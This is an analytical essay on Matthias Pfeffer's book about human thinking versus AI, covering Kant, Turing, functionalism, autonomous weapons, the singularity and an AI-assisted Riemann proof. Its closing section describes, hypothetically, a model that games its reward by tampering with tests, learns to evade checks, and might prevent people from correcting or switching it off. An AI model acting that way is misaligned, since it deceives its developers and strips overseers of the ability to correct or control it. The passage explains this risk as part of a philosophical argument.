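# Matthias Pfeffer's argument in "Menschliches Denken und Künstliche Intelligenz" (2021)

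## The author, the book and the questions it asks

*Menschliches Denken und Künstliche Intelligenz* ("Human Thinking and Artificial Intelligence") is a book by the German journalist and philosopher Matthias Pfeffer about how artificial intelligence (AI) affects human reason. Dietz, a Bonn publisher with roots in German social democracy, released the 184-page paperback in October 2021. Pfeffer argues that machine computation differs from human thinking, and he urges readers to think for themselves when they use AI.

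The subtitle, *Eine Aufforderung*, is harder to put into English. An *Aufforderung* is a request with some force behind it, and "call" comes closest. Pfeffer's first-person profile for Medientage, a German media conference, translates it as "An Invitation", and his speaker page at PublicSpaces has "A call for Action". Dietz describes the book as both an invitation to reflect on the seductive power of intelligent technology and a call not to deploy that technology without human thought.

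The questions of the 2021 book are taken here from Dietz's description. The reasoning behind them comes from books Pfeffer co-wrote before and after it, and each claim is credited to the book that contains it.

### Pfeffer and his other books

Pfeffer, born in 1961, studied philosophy in Hamburg under Herbert Schnädelbach, a former student of Theodor Adorno who wrote at length on the concept of reason. Pfeffer then went into journalism and, by his own account for Medientage, started as a war reporter in Yugoslavia, Iraq, Somalia and Russia. For 20 years he was managing director and editor-in-chief of FOCUS TV, a production company he co-founded. He set up his own firm, PfefferMedia, in 2019 and has since worked as a writer, consultant and producer.

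Pfeffer's academic posts came after the 2021 book. In 2022 he was a visiting professor at the University of Bergamo, where he focused on the epistemology of AI (what such systems can be said to know, and how anyone could tell). From 2023 he lectured on digitisation and democracy at the Technical University of Munich. That year he founded the Council for European Public Space, a non-profit think tank that campaigns for a pan-European platform for news and information. He has also advised the European Broadcasting Union, the association of Europe's public broadcasters. He comes from an industry that lost audience and advertising to the technology companies, and he works for an alternative to them, so he is not a neutral observer. This is no reason to reject what he says about thinking, but it helps to explain why he moves so quickly from philosophical questions to questions about power.

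Pfeffer's first book on AI, *Prinzip Mensch* (2020), was about power. He wrote it with Paul Nemitz, a lawyer and long-time director for fundamental rights at the European Commission. In the enlarged English edition, *The Human Imperative* (2023), Nemitz and Pfeffer start from the position that AI has to be considered together with the business models and wealth of the companies that own it, chiefly Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft. Most of the book's more than 560 pages deal with those companies, their lobbying and the state of the public sphere. A small part near the end covers the philosophy of mind, and there they treat autonomy as having two elements, subjectivity and rationality. They take one heading in that part, on what it means to "orientate in thinking", from the title of an essay by Immanuel Kant.

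*Menschliches Denken und Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021) takes up that smaller theme. Pfeffer wrote it alone, at about a third of the length, and made reason central to the argument rather than secondary. The Deutsche Digitale Bibliothek catalogues the book under the subject terms digitalisation, artificial intelligence, algorithm, robot, automation, society, future and self-determination.

Five years later Pfeffer again co-wrote a book with Nemitz, along with Jürgen Pfeffer, who holds the chair of computational social science at the Technical University of Munich. *The Open Future and Its Enemies* (Pfeffer, Pfeffer and Nemitz, 2026) was published in April 2026 by Dietz and the Foundation for European Progressive Studies, a political foundation in Brussels. The title adapts Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. The three authors contend that nobody can calculate the future, and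 that a society gives up its freedom if it lets machines make decisions based on such calculations. In both the English and German editions they refuse to rule out an AI more powerful than human beings, but only in the German, *Die offene Zukunft und ihre Feinde* (2026), do they add that it would in all likelihood never fully attain human thinking.

### The questions

According to Dietz's description, Pfeffer asks what the "intelligent" machines around us do to us, what AI does to our reason, and whether we understand how it both serves and rules us. He answers that we don't, and that this lack of clarity is deliberate. Engineers speak of autonomous cars and autonomous weapons, but Pfeffer asks whether a machine can be autonomous at all. He also asks what to make of the thesis that a superintelligence, an AI far beyond the best human minds, will one day replace human beings, and what people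 have to do today if they want to live self-determined lives tomorrow.

These questions call for different kinds of answers. How AI affects reason is at least partly an empirical question, since one could study whether people who hand their decisions to software become worse at deciding. Whether a machine can be autonomous depends first on what "autonomous" means. Engineers call a system autonomous if it operates without step-by-step human control, as a robot vacuum cleaner does. For Kant, autonomy means giving oneself the law one acts on, and it is far from obvious that anything other than a person could be autonomous in this sense. The claim that AI will replace human beings is a prediction, which events can confirm or refute. The last question is about politics and personal conduct, and facts about machines are not enough to settle it.

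Still, the questions are connected. If a machine cannot set its own ends, then whatever it does serves ends that somebody else has set, which raises the question of who set them. The description points to digital corporations. It warns that a liberal democracy that stays passive may one day fall under the power of these companies and their "intelligent artificial" accomplices.

The charge that the confusion is deliberate needs more support than the rest because it is a claim about motives. Some evidence appears in the later books. In their foreword of April 2023, Nemitz and Pfeffer point out that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had declined to publish its algorithms and training data, officially for security reasons. Pfeffer and colleagues add that the industry describes its products in words taken from human life, such as "thinking", "learning" and "attention", which they consider marketing.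 OpenAI chose secrecy, but a company can hide its methods from competitors without wanting to confuse the public about what thinking is. Researchers also used some of the borrowed words decades before there were products to sell. Pfeffer and colleagues themselves note that "neuron" has been used for computer models since the 1940s. It seems safer to say that the confusion is useful to the companies than that they planned it.

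### Algorithm, machine learning, language model

An algorithm, such as long division, is a finite list of steps that leads from an input to a result. A machine can carry out the steps because this does not require knowing what the numbers stand for. Computation is the transformation of symbols or numbers by such procedures.

In early AI programs, people wrote out the steps and the knowledge the program used. Pfeffer and colleagues illustrate this with rules for classifying vehicles. Four wheels and an engine make a car, two wheels and an engine make a motorbike, and two wheels without an engine make a bicycle. Such rules are easy to read and check, but this approach fails when nobody can state the rule. Adults recognise a handwritten 5, even a smudged one, but hardly anyone could write a definition that covers all the 5s people produce.

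Machine learning uses examples instead of written rules. In the authors' main example, a program has to recognise handwritten digits. It divides each image into 28 × 28 fields and records the grey value of each field as a number from 0 (white) to 255 (black), which turns the image into a list of 784 numbers. These go into a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes a result to the next layer. The last layer has ten outputs, which give the probability of each digit.

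At first the weights are random and the network guesses. During training the program compares each guess with the correct answer, which a person has supplied, and shifts the weights a little so that the correct answer would have been more likely. After a great many repetitions the network also gets most new images right. Pfeffer and colleagues put the size of their example at 109,386 adjustable numbers, or parameters. The figure fits a network with two inner layers of 128 and 64 units:

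784 × 128 + 128 × 64 + 64 × 10 = 109,184 weights,

plus one further adjustable number for each of the 202 units after the input. Nowhere among these numbers is there a sentence that says what a 5 looks like. This is what people mean when they call such a system a black box: the engineers can inspect every number and still be unable to say why a particular image came out as a 5.

A language model applies the same method to text. Since a network works only with numbers, it must first turn words into numbers, which Pfeffer and colleagues explain with a football pitch. A hundred people line up from left to right by income, then walk forward according to age. Each person's position is now a pair of numbers, and people with similar incomes and ages stand near each other. A language model places words in the same way, but along hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and words that occur in similar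 surroundings end up close together. On the usual scale of closeness, from −1 to 1, an early Google system scored "backpack" and "laptop" at 0.49 and "backpack" and "table" at −0.11.

The authors apply these scores to a sentence about Peter, who puts the laptop on the table "because it doesn't fit in his backpack". The laptop has the higher score and is what "it" refers to. But the scores are fixed, so the laptop would still have the higher score if Peter had put it on the table because "it" was easier to reach than his backpack, where "it" is the table. A model therefore has to take the whole sentence into account. In 2017, researchers at Google published a method for this called "attention". For each word, the network calculates how much weight to give every other word in the text. The network design built around this method is the transformer, the T in ChatGPT.

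The model then calculates a probability for every word in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and the program picks a likely one. The program adds that word to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next, until it picks a marker that means "stop". In a chatbot, the starting text contains the user's question and some hidden instructions from the company, such as to be helpful and honest.

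Predicting the next word is only the first stage of training, however. Companies then use reinforcement learning, in which the system produces answers, is rewarded or penalised for them, and has its weights adjusted to make rewarded answers more likely. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct. Pfeffer and colleagues describe this stage too, but they also write that language models represent only the average of human knowledge. That fits the first stage much better than the second, because rewarding correct solutions trains the system towards something other than typical text. Pfeffer and colleagues also describe agents, which are language models with access to other software, so that they can book a hotel as well as recommend one.

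### From 2021 to late 2026

Hardly any of this was familiar to the general public when Pfeffer's book appeared. OpenAI had introduced the language model GPT-3 in 2020, but in October 2021 software developers still had to join a waiting list to use it. Dietz's description of the book mentions cars and weapons but not chatbots, and none of the library's subject terms concerns language. ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, thirteen months after the book (Pfeffer and colleagues misdate it to September). In their foreword of April 2023, Nemitz and Pfeffer called the technology "rather clumsy" but wrote that ChatGPT had made their analysis more pressing, because people organise their thinking and knowledge through language.

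Three years on, few people would choose that word. By late 2026 language models work as agents, alone or in large teams. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. That spring, Pfeffer and colleagues had expected progress in language models to flatten out into "Google on steroids", a better way of retrieving what people already know. They also thought that inventing new things would remain out of AI's reach for the foreseeable future. The new mathematical proofs are hard to reconcile with either expectation.

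## Why Pfeffer says computing is not thinking

On Pfeffer's view, a machine could outdo every living mathematician and still not be thinking. Dietz's description of the 2021 book contrasts human thinking with artificial intelligence but doesn't explain how they differ, so the explanation has to come from the 2026 book. There, Pfeffer and colleagues argue that a machine cannot think, judge, give reasons for its output, or examine a moral question. They argue that when a chatbot displays a message that it is thinking, it is only calculating a reply from statistics.

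The three authors do not lay this out step by step. The following is a reconstruction:

1. Computation follows procedures that a machine can carry out without grasping what the symbols mean.
2. Thinking requires understanding something, judging it, and answering for the judgement with reasons.
3. No amount of computation adds up to understanding, judging and answering.
4. Computing and thinking are therefore different kinds of thing, and anyone who equates them makes a category error.

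The term "category error" comes from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle imagines a visitor who has seen all the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asks where the university is, as if it were one more building. The term appears neither in Dietz's description nor in the chapter of the 2026 book on the limits of technology. Pfeffer and colleagues write of anthropomorphisation and deception instead. Ryle's argument would also be awkward for them to use, because he coined the term to attack the idea that the mind is a hidden thing behind what people do. A critic who looks for the real thinking behind a machine's performance comes close to that idea.

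Pfeffer argues that computing is not thinking by contrasting two "spaces". AI systems calculate in a mathematical space governed by probability, whereas humans think in a space of reasons and justifications. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella because she has seen dark clouds. The clouds are her reason, and she can defend it or give it up if someone points out that the clouds are moving away. Nerve cells also fired and caused her arm to move, but nobody would ask her to defend that. A network's output has causes of this sort in its weights and input, but Pfeffer denies that it has reasons.

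### The philosophers Pfeffer draws on

Pfeffer and colleagues rely most on Kant, repeating his call to have the courage to use one's own understanding. They credit both Kant and Hannah Arendt with the idea that freedom is the ability to begin something new. Arendt traced this ability to birth, because every person born is unlike anyone before. Pfeffer and colleagues also adopt Karl Popper's view that knowledge consists of hypotheses open to refutation, so people learn from their mistakes rather than from piling up data.

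In 2020, Nemitz and Pfeffer named Kant and Jürgen Habermas among their models. They quoted Habermas's view that the purpose of philosophy is to help people reach a rational understanding of themselves and the world. In their preface, written in the first weeks of the Covid pandemic, they ranked Socrates' knowledge of his own ignorance above the supposed omniscience of AI. Governments at the time had to act before anyone knew how the virus would behave, and they concluded that people cannot leave such decisions to machines.

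These thinkers explain why Pfeffer cares about thinking, but they offer little help in working out what a machine would have to lack in order not to think. On that question the 2026 book relies more on the German psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs, citing him for the idea that human reason depends on a living body and its senses. Hegglin (2021), in *Verteidigung des Menschen*, quotes Fuchs describing thinking as *Probehandeln*, or "trial action", a term of Freud's. We put ourselves into an imagined situation and act as if it were real. A chess program does something similar when it tries out moves before choosing one. But nothing happens to the program if it chooses badly, whereas Pfeffer and colleagues stress that human beings have to live with the consequences of their decisions.

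### Kant's regress

An argument in Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) seems well suited to Pfeffer's position. Kant separates the ability to form rules from judgement, the ability to decide whether a particular case falls under a rule. He argues that judgement cannot itself consist of following rules.

Suppose a hospital tells its staff to treat urgent cases first. Someone has to decide which cases are urgent, so the hospital adds a rule that a high fever counts. Someone then has to decide what counts as high, so the hospital sets the limit at 39 degrees. But a newborn with a temperature of 38.5 may be urgent too. Any rule for applying these rules would itself have to be applied, so at some point a person has to see that the case fits. Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise but nobody can teach. He remarked that a doctor may know all the rules of medicine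 and still make mistakes in applying them.

Pfeffer and colleagues list judgement among the abilities that machines lack, but they do not use the regress in their chapter on the limits of technology. Schreier (2025) does connect AI with Kant's concept when writing about adult education in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Bildung*, and argues that AI cannot replace independent thinking.

The regress argument works well against early AI. A programmer who tells a machine that cars have four wheels must also tell it what a wheel looks like in a photograph, then what a half-hidden wheel looks like, and so on. The argument works less well against trained networks, because they learn from examples, and Kant thought that examples sharpen judgement. He compared examples to a baby walker.

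One could reply for Pfeffer that although nobody writes a rule for recognising a 5, the machine still follows exact rules for multiplying and adding the numbers in the network. *Von Menschen und Maschinen* (Hutmacher and Wendt, 2026) describes the Turing machine, Alan Turing's simple mathematical model of a computer, as showing how clear rules and step-by-step processing of symbols can solve any computable task. This description fits a neural network on an ordinary computer as much as it fits long division, so premise 1 stands.

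Kant's argument does not necessarily apply to the network. A processor multiplies because its builders designed it to, without consulting a rule and then needing another rule to apply it. The regress therefore stops in the machine, as it must somehow stop in us. Kant shows that judging cannot always depend on consulting a further rule, but this does not show that a mechanism cannot judge.

### Gödel and Turing on the limits of machines

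Pfeffer and colleagues use two theorems from mathematical logic in place of Kant's regress. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms and mechanical rules that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A few years later Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

The idea behind Turing's proof is to suppose that such a program, H, exists and derive a contradiction. Someone could then write another program, D, which reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. D runs forever if H's answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When D is given its own text, it therefore runs forever if H's answer is that D stops, and stops if H's answer is that D runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

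Pfeffer and colleagues infer that no AI can be infallible, which is right if "infallible" means giving a correct answer to every possible question. But this does not separate computing from thinking, because no human can decide for every program whether it stops, either. Turing made this point in 1950, when he replied to critics that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free of such limits. Pfeffer and colleagues agree, since they describe all thinking, human or machine, as "necessarily limited, fallible and incomplete".

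They also claim that machines can become more intelligent only by making more errors, so a machine more intelligent than humans would also be more fallible. The theorem doesn't support this. It rules out a program that answers every such question correctly, but a program that answers more of them than its predecessor need not get more wrong, and it can leave a question unanswered.

### Does performance count?

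Turing's 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, challenges premise 2. He considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Turing saw no good reason to deny that a machine thinks if it does well enough in this game. He answered the objection that the machine might feel nothing by saying that we cannot look inside other people either, so we judge them by what they say and do and politely assume that everyone thinks.

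Pfeffer and colleagues think the test gives rise to a deception in which people project their own intelligence onto a machine that imitates them. Their best evidence is ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in 1966. It used simple rules to turn a user's statements into replies like a psychotherapist's. Weizenbaum's secretary knew how simple it was, but still asked him to leave the room so that she could confide in it.

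ELIZA shows that people credit machines with understanding far too easily. But it damages Turing's test less than it seems to, because Turing's interrogator is trying to expose the machine, and the secretary who talked to ELIZA was not. A better objection to Turing is that a company that trains a model on human writing, and rewards it for answers people like, will get something that sounds human whether or not it understands anything. Sounding human is therefore weak evidence that a model understands. With other people we have more to go on than their words, since they have bodies like ours and learned to speak as we did. The objection does not apply, however, when a machine does something it could not have copied from anyone.

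Premise 2 has another difficulty, unrelated to machines. A two-year-old who works out how to reach a biscuit is thinking, and most people would say the same of a crow that bends a wire into a hook. Neither can answer for a judgement with reasons, so if thinking requires this, neither of them thinks. Pfeffer's argument is easier to defend if "thinking" means what the Kantian tradition calls reason, the ability to set ends, give grounds and examine one's own thinking. But the argument then doesn't cover many simpler things that people also call thinking.

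### The functionalist reply

The argument depends most on premise 3, which functionalists reject. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. For example, a drinks machine that charges two euros is in the state "one euro paid" if another euro will make it release a can, whether it runs on cogs or microchips. If pain, belief and understanding are like this, a computer could have them. Stapelfeldt, who specialises in the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, asks whether someone could rebuild self-consciousness, intelligence and feeling in a computer if they are purely physical.

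Functionalists can also point to the brain. No single nerve cell understands German. Each cell fires or stays silent depending on the signals that reach it, yet a person with about 86 billion of them can understand German. So even if no step in a process requires understanding, the whole may still understand. Premise 3 therefore does not follow from premise 1, and Pfeffer needs a further reason for it.

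One of the two reasons the 2026 book offers is that language models have no contact with the world. They relate words to other words, but nothing ties the words to things. A child who has seen one picture of a giraffe will recognise the animal at the zoo, whereas an image-recognition system needs thousands of pictures. This is a fair criticism of a model trained only on text, but it concerns how people have built and trained particular machines. Engineers can attach cameras and arms to a computer, or let a program act and learn from the results, so the lack of contact doesn't show that computing itself can't be thinking.

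The other reason is that nothing is at stake for a machine. A judge who sends an innocent person to prison can feel shame, explain herself and lose her office. Better sensors would not give a program anything to lose. But this seems to me the wrong kind of difference for some of what premise 3 has to prove.

 

Having something at stake matters to whether a machine can take responsibility for a judgement, but not to whether it can understand one. A student who solves a puzzle in her head for fun is thinking, even though she has nothing at stake.

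### Gabriel, Brödner and Hui

Another critic of AI, the Bonn philosopher Markus Gabriel, distinguishes thinking from computing on different grounds. In *Der Sinn des Denkens* (2018), he argues that thinking is a sense, like sight or hearing. Just as we normally perceive colours only by sight, we can grasp some parts of reality only by thought. He holds that this sense depends on biology and that nobody can rebuild it in silicon. Computers, he writes, think no more than the filing folders in an old-fashioned office. Yet he also describes human intelligence as a kind of artificial intelligence, because people have shaped it through history and culture.

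Gabriel's view copes better than Pfeffer's with the crow, since an animal needs no reasons to have a sense. It also rules machines out more firmly, because no improvement in what they do would make them alive. But the comparison with sight does not settle much. Pfeffer and colleagues deny that the cameras of a self-driving car see, and a functionalist would ask what is missing if the car reliably brakes for a child. The same dispute simply returns for thinking. (Gabriel has since argued, in an interview with Frank, in *Interview mit Markus Gabriel*, that AI can improve our moral judgement.)

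Peter Brödner, a German engineer who has long written about computers at work, stays closest to premise 1. He separates formal operations on signs, which a computer can perform, from the interpretation of signs, which belongs to human practice. This describes the difference clearly but does not answer the functionalist's question about the brain.

Yuk Hui, a philosopher of technology in Rotterdam, goes back to Kant. According to Erasmus School of Philosophy's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* (2026), his book *Kant Machine* examines the limits of AI, and he disputes that larger datasets will automatically produce machines that know something. He refers to "Funes the Memorious", a story by Jorge Luis Borges about a man who remembers everything he has ever perceived. Funes has all the data but can hardly form a general concept. It annoys him that a dog seen from the side at 3:14 should have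 the same name as the dog seen from the front a minute later.

The story is a good warning against confusing memory with thought, but a trained network is not much like Funes. The digit-recognition network treats thousands of different shapes as the same number, which is the kind of generalizing he finds so hard. Hui is still right that more data does not guarantee knowledge. Testing can show whether more data helps in a given case.

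### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 a machine helped to do something that nobody could have copied. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which begins as a simple sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, where it equals zero at infinitely many points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all of these zeros lie on the line where the real part of s is ½, except for the easily understood ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

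On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

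Pfeffer's argument easily accounts for Lean, which checks 17 million lines without understanding what a prime number is and so is a clear example of premise 1. How the proof was found is harder to explain. Alpöge guided the approach, which gives some support to the view that he did the thinking and Claude the calculating. But Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

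Claude is unlikely to have found the proof by brute trial and error. Even if there were only 100 possible moves at each step, a proof of just 50 steps would have 100⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible sequences, far more than any computer could try. Something had to pick out the promising moves, which we would call judgement in a human mathematician.

Pfeffer's remaining answer is that Claude did work that people have to think to do, but did it without thinking. This is consistent, just as a crane can lift a load without muscles. But he can then no longer infer from what machines are what they will fail to achieve. Pfeffer and colleagues make this inference when they write that AI systems, being trained on averages, "can never achieve this innovative power of billions of different brains". Whatever Claude lacks, it didn't need it to solve the most famous problem in mathematics, and no average of existing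 texts contained the proof, because nobody had found it before.

So, given the proof, Pfeffer can defend the claim that computing is not thinking only as a claim about what thinking is, and he would still have to say what could count against it. We usually judge whether someone understands a piece of mathematics by whether they can explain it, shorten it or extend it to a related problem. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions. Michael Rubinstein (November 2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed both results by computer, along with a later version of only 76,000 lines. If achievements like these count as signs of understanding, they are evidence against premise 3. If no achievement could count, premise 3 is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about machines beyond what follows from how we defined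 "thinking".

The proof does not affect the part of premise 2 about answering for a judgement. Alpöge put his name to the result and would have had to withdraw it if it had failed. This matters less in mathematics than elsewhere, because Lean can check a proof regardless of who or what produced it. Pfeffer and colleagues mention two problems that nobody can translate into an algorithm: what justice is and how to live one's own life. No tool like Lean can check the answers to these, and someone has to take responsibility for them.

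## Machine autonomy, superintelligence and the transhumanist story

Pfeffer asks whether a machine can be autonomous in Kant's sense, as it would have to be to take responsibility for an answer. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a man who needs money and considers borrowing it with a promise to repay that he knows he can't keep. The man asks whether everyone could act on this rule. They couldn't, because nobody would believe such promises any more. He is autonomous if he refrains for this reason, because he then obeys a law that his own reason has given him, but not if he refrains only because he fears the police.

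A self-driving car is autonomous only in the engineering sense that it needs no driver. It can't judge whether a trip is worth making. Its software works out the lane and the speed, but the passenger picks the destination and the manufacturer decides what counts as good driving.

Pfeffer and colleagues use "autonomy" in different senses. They first describe an autonomous AI as one that can set its own rules, but later deny that AI can achieve "true autonomy", which they say rests on insight and free self-determination. They give as their reason that the inside of the black box is dark. This is a poor reason, because it concerns what engineers can see, and nobody can read a person's reasons off her nerve cells either. Kant doubted that we ever fully know even our own motives. A better argument would be that a machine gets its goals from training and cannot examine or reject them. People also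 get many of their goals from upbringing, but they can sometimes give them up for a reason.

### Autonomous weapons

With weapons, confusing the two senses can let people escape blame. In an interview for the bpb, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, Thomas Reintjes describes a continuum. At one end, a person steers the weapon by remote control. Further along, the machine finds possible targets and a person gives the order to fire. At the far end, a person only sends the machine on its mission.

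Suppose a drone of this last kind mistakes a wedding for a military convoy. If the drone were autonomous in Kant's sense, it would be to blame. But no court can punish a drone, so in practice nobody would answer for the deaths. If the drone is autonomous only in the engineering sense, it resembles a landmine, and we blame the army that laid a mine even though nobody controls it when it explodes.

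The comparison works less well for weapons that learn. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we cannot fairly blame makers or operators for behaviour they could not predict. One proposed solution is an "ethical governor", software that is supposed to stop a weapon from acting wrongly. Matthias rejects the idea of drones that act morally in an interview with Reisener and Lehr, *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden* (2012).

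Lawmakers could close part of the gap by making whoever deploys a weapon pay for the harm it causes, even if they did nothing wrong, as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite. This would settle who owes compensation but not who is guilty, because a war crime generally requires intent, and the officer who sent the drone did not intend to kill wedding guests. Pfeffer's distinction rules out the machine as the culprit, but it does not establish which person is guilty.

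Governments have only begun to work on rules for autonomous weapons. At UN talks in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules for weapons that identify and attack targets "with varying degrees of autonomy", but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The forum decides by consensus, so a single country can stop an agreement. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

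### Kurzweil's singularity

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who later joined Google, is the best-known source of the thesis that a superintelligence will replace human beings. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicts a singularity in 2045. He argues that progress is exponential because each generation of technology helps to build the next, and that people underestimate it because they expect it to be steady. For example, thirty one-metre steps cover 30 metres, but one metre doubled thirty times is 2³⁰ metres, or more than a billion, which is further than the moon and back.

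The British mathematician I. J. Good made a related argument in 1965, which Pfeffer and colleagues quote. Because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that far surpassed us at every intellectual task would design better machines than we can, and those would design better ones still. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

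His argument leaves open how fast this would go. If the first doubling of ability took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

But if each improvement were harder to find than the last, the doublings could take longer and longer, and there would be no explosion. Shortages of chips and electricity could also slow them.

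*Menschliche und künstliche Intelligenz* (Fuchs, 2021) describes the singularity as the moment when AI becomes conscious and begins to advance towards superintelligence. Kurzweil also expects conscious machines, but his date for the singularity, 2045, marks a change in capability. He predicted that the non-biological intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. The belief that machines can never be conscious is therefore a reason to dismiss the singularity as Fuchs describes it, but not Kurzweil's prediction about capability.

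Transhumanists see overcoming our biology as a continuation of medicine. They argue that if doctors may repair a failing heart, they may also build a better one or slow ageing. Katholische Akademie in Bayern's *Digitale Aufruestung* distinguishes two waves of this thinking. Transhumanists of the older wave hope to remedy human defects, including moral ones, step by step until human civilisation has become a technical one. Those of the newer wave expect human-made technology to replace humans. Kurzweil is closer to the older wave, since he thinks people will merge with their machines.

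### What Pfeffer says is wrong with it

Pfeffer and colleagues object above all to the claim that any of this is inevitable. They borrow Popper's argument that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on future discoveries, and we can't calculate today what people will discover tomorrow without making the discovery ourselves.

Popper's argument is a good one against treating 2045 as a fixed date, but it rules out less than the book's case requires. In 2005 nobody could describe the chips of 2025 in detail, yet it was reasonable to expect them to be faster. An open future could also include superintelligence, so Popper's argument doesn't support the book's own prediction that invention will stay out of AI's reach.

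They also compare the faith in AI to an idea of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the position of every body, and could calculate the whole future from them. They argue that quantum mechanics rules this out. However, a superintelligence would only have to predict and plan better than we do, just as a chess program beats the world champion without calculating every possible game.

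In the German edition, Pfeffer and colleagues call the idea of a machine-optimised future a *Heilsversprechen*, a promise of salvation. They see the transhumanist story as a religion because it treats human beings as defective, promises release from illness and death, and claims to know where history is going. They add that priests in antiquity gained power by predicting the flooding of the Nile, and that people who claim to calculate the future gain power in the same way today. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger uses the same word in an interview with Technology Review (2025) and connects it with the fear of death, which people have long eased with religions and ideologies that promise some kind of survival.

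The comparison may explain why people believe the prediction on thin evidence, but it doesn't show that the prediction is false. People prayed for deliverance from smallpox long before there was a vaccine. Not everyone who expects superintelligence looks forward to it, either. Pfeffer and colleagues themselves cite Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and puts the chance that a superintelligent AI will turn against humanity at 10 to 20 per cent.

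In their view, the story serves the technology companies and their investors, because there is little point in voting on superior machines if they are coming whatever we do. The authors think investors are betting on monopolies rather than immortality. One of their examples is Elon Musk, who in 2025 persuaded Tesla's shareholders to approve a pay plan worth about a trillion dollars if he meets all his targets. Musk argued that he would not feel comfortable building a "robot army" without personal control over it, using a worry about dangerous robots as a reason to give their maker more power.

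### Is the confusion intended?

In 2021, Pfeffer alleges that the public's lack of clarity about AI is intended (*gewollt*), which goes further than saying that the story is useful to companies. Dietz's description does not identify who intends it or give any evidence.

The 2026 book is more specific. Pfeffer and colleagues blame people who want to conquer markets and gain political power, and who deliberately create the impression that there is no alternative to AI. The English edition calls the promises of an all-powerful AI a "massive deception". The German edition uses *Betrug*, which also means fraud and therefore requires intent.

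Besides OpenAI's secrecy and the industry's borrowed vocabulary, the authors point out that developers make chatbots speak as "I" and feign abilities they lack to gain users' trust. The use of "I" is at least partly a design choice, since a company could train a chatbot to avoid it. But a model trained on human writing will pick up the word anyway, and a company may keep it because people find such a chatbot easier to use.

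The authors also accuse Facebook of studying the harm its products do, ending the studies and withholding the results, much as the tobacco industry did. Their source is a November 2025 Reuters report on allegations in US court filings. If the allegations are true, the company hid what it knew about social media and mental health. That would be good evidence that a technology company is capable of such concealment, but not that anyone set out to confuse the public about what AI is.

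Stronger evidence would be something like the 1969 memo in which an executive at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". Pfeffer and his co-authors cite nothing comparable about AI. Internal records showing that companies tried to correct misunderstandings, even when this reduced sales, would count against the charge. So would evidence that the companies are confused themselves, and Pfeffer and his co-authors already give some when they say that even the programmers cannot see into the black box.

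The charge could also become impossible to refute. Pfeffer and colleagues treat the promises of paradise as propaganda and call talk of a superintelligence that wipes out humanity largely "a diversionary tactic". If both promises and warnings count as signs of deception, nothing a company says could count as evidence against the charge. It is better to judge a warning by whether its argument is sound, whoever gives it.

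### Danger without thought

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported that month in *'Sock puppets'*. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading.

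Suppose developers reward a model whenever the program it writes passes a set of tests. The model can earn the reward by writing a good program or by tampering with the tests, so the developers may end up with a model that is good at evading checks. A much more capable model might earn even more reward by preventing people from correcting it or switching it off.

None of these steps requires the model to be conscious or autonomous in Kant's sense. A virus can kill millions of people without having any thoughts. So even if Pfeffer is right that machines don't think, we can infer little from that about how dangerous they are. Pfeffer and colleagues accept that machines can do massive damage without consciousness, and that an AI which only simulates thinking could gain more power of control than humans have.

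The example also weakens the inference that a machine that cannot set its own ends must serve someone else's. A model that tampers with its tests isn't doing what its developers wanted, even though it has not given itself a law.

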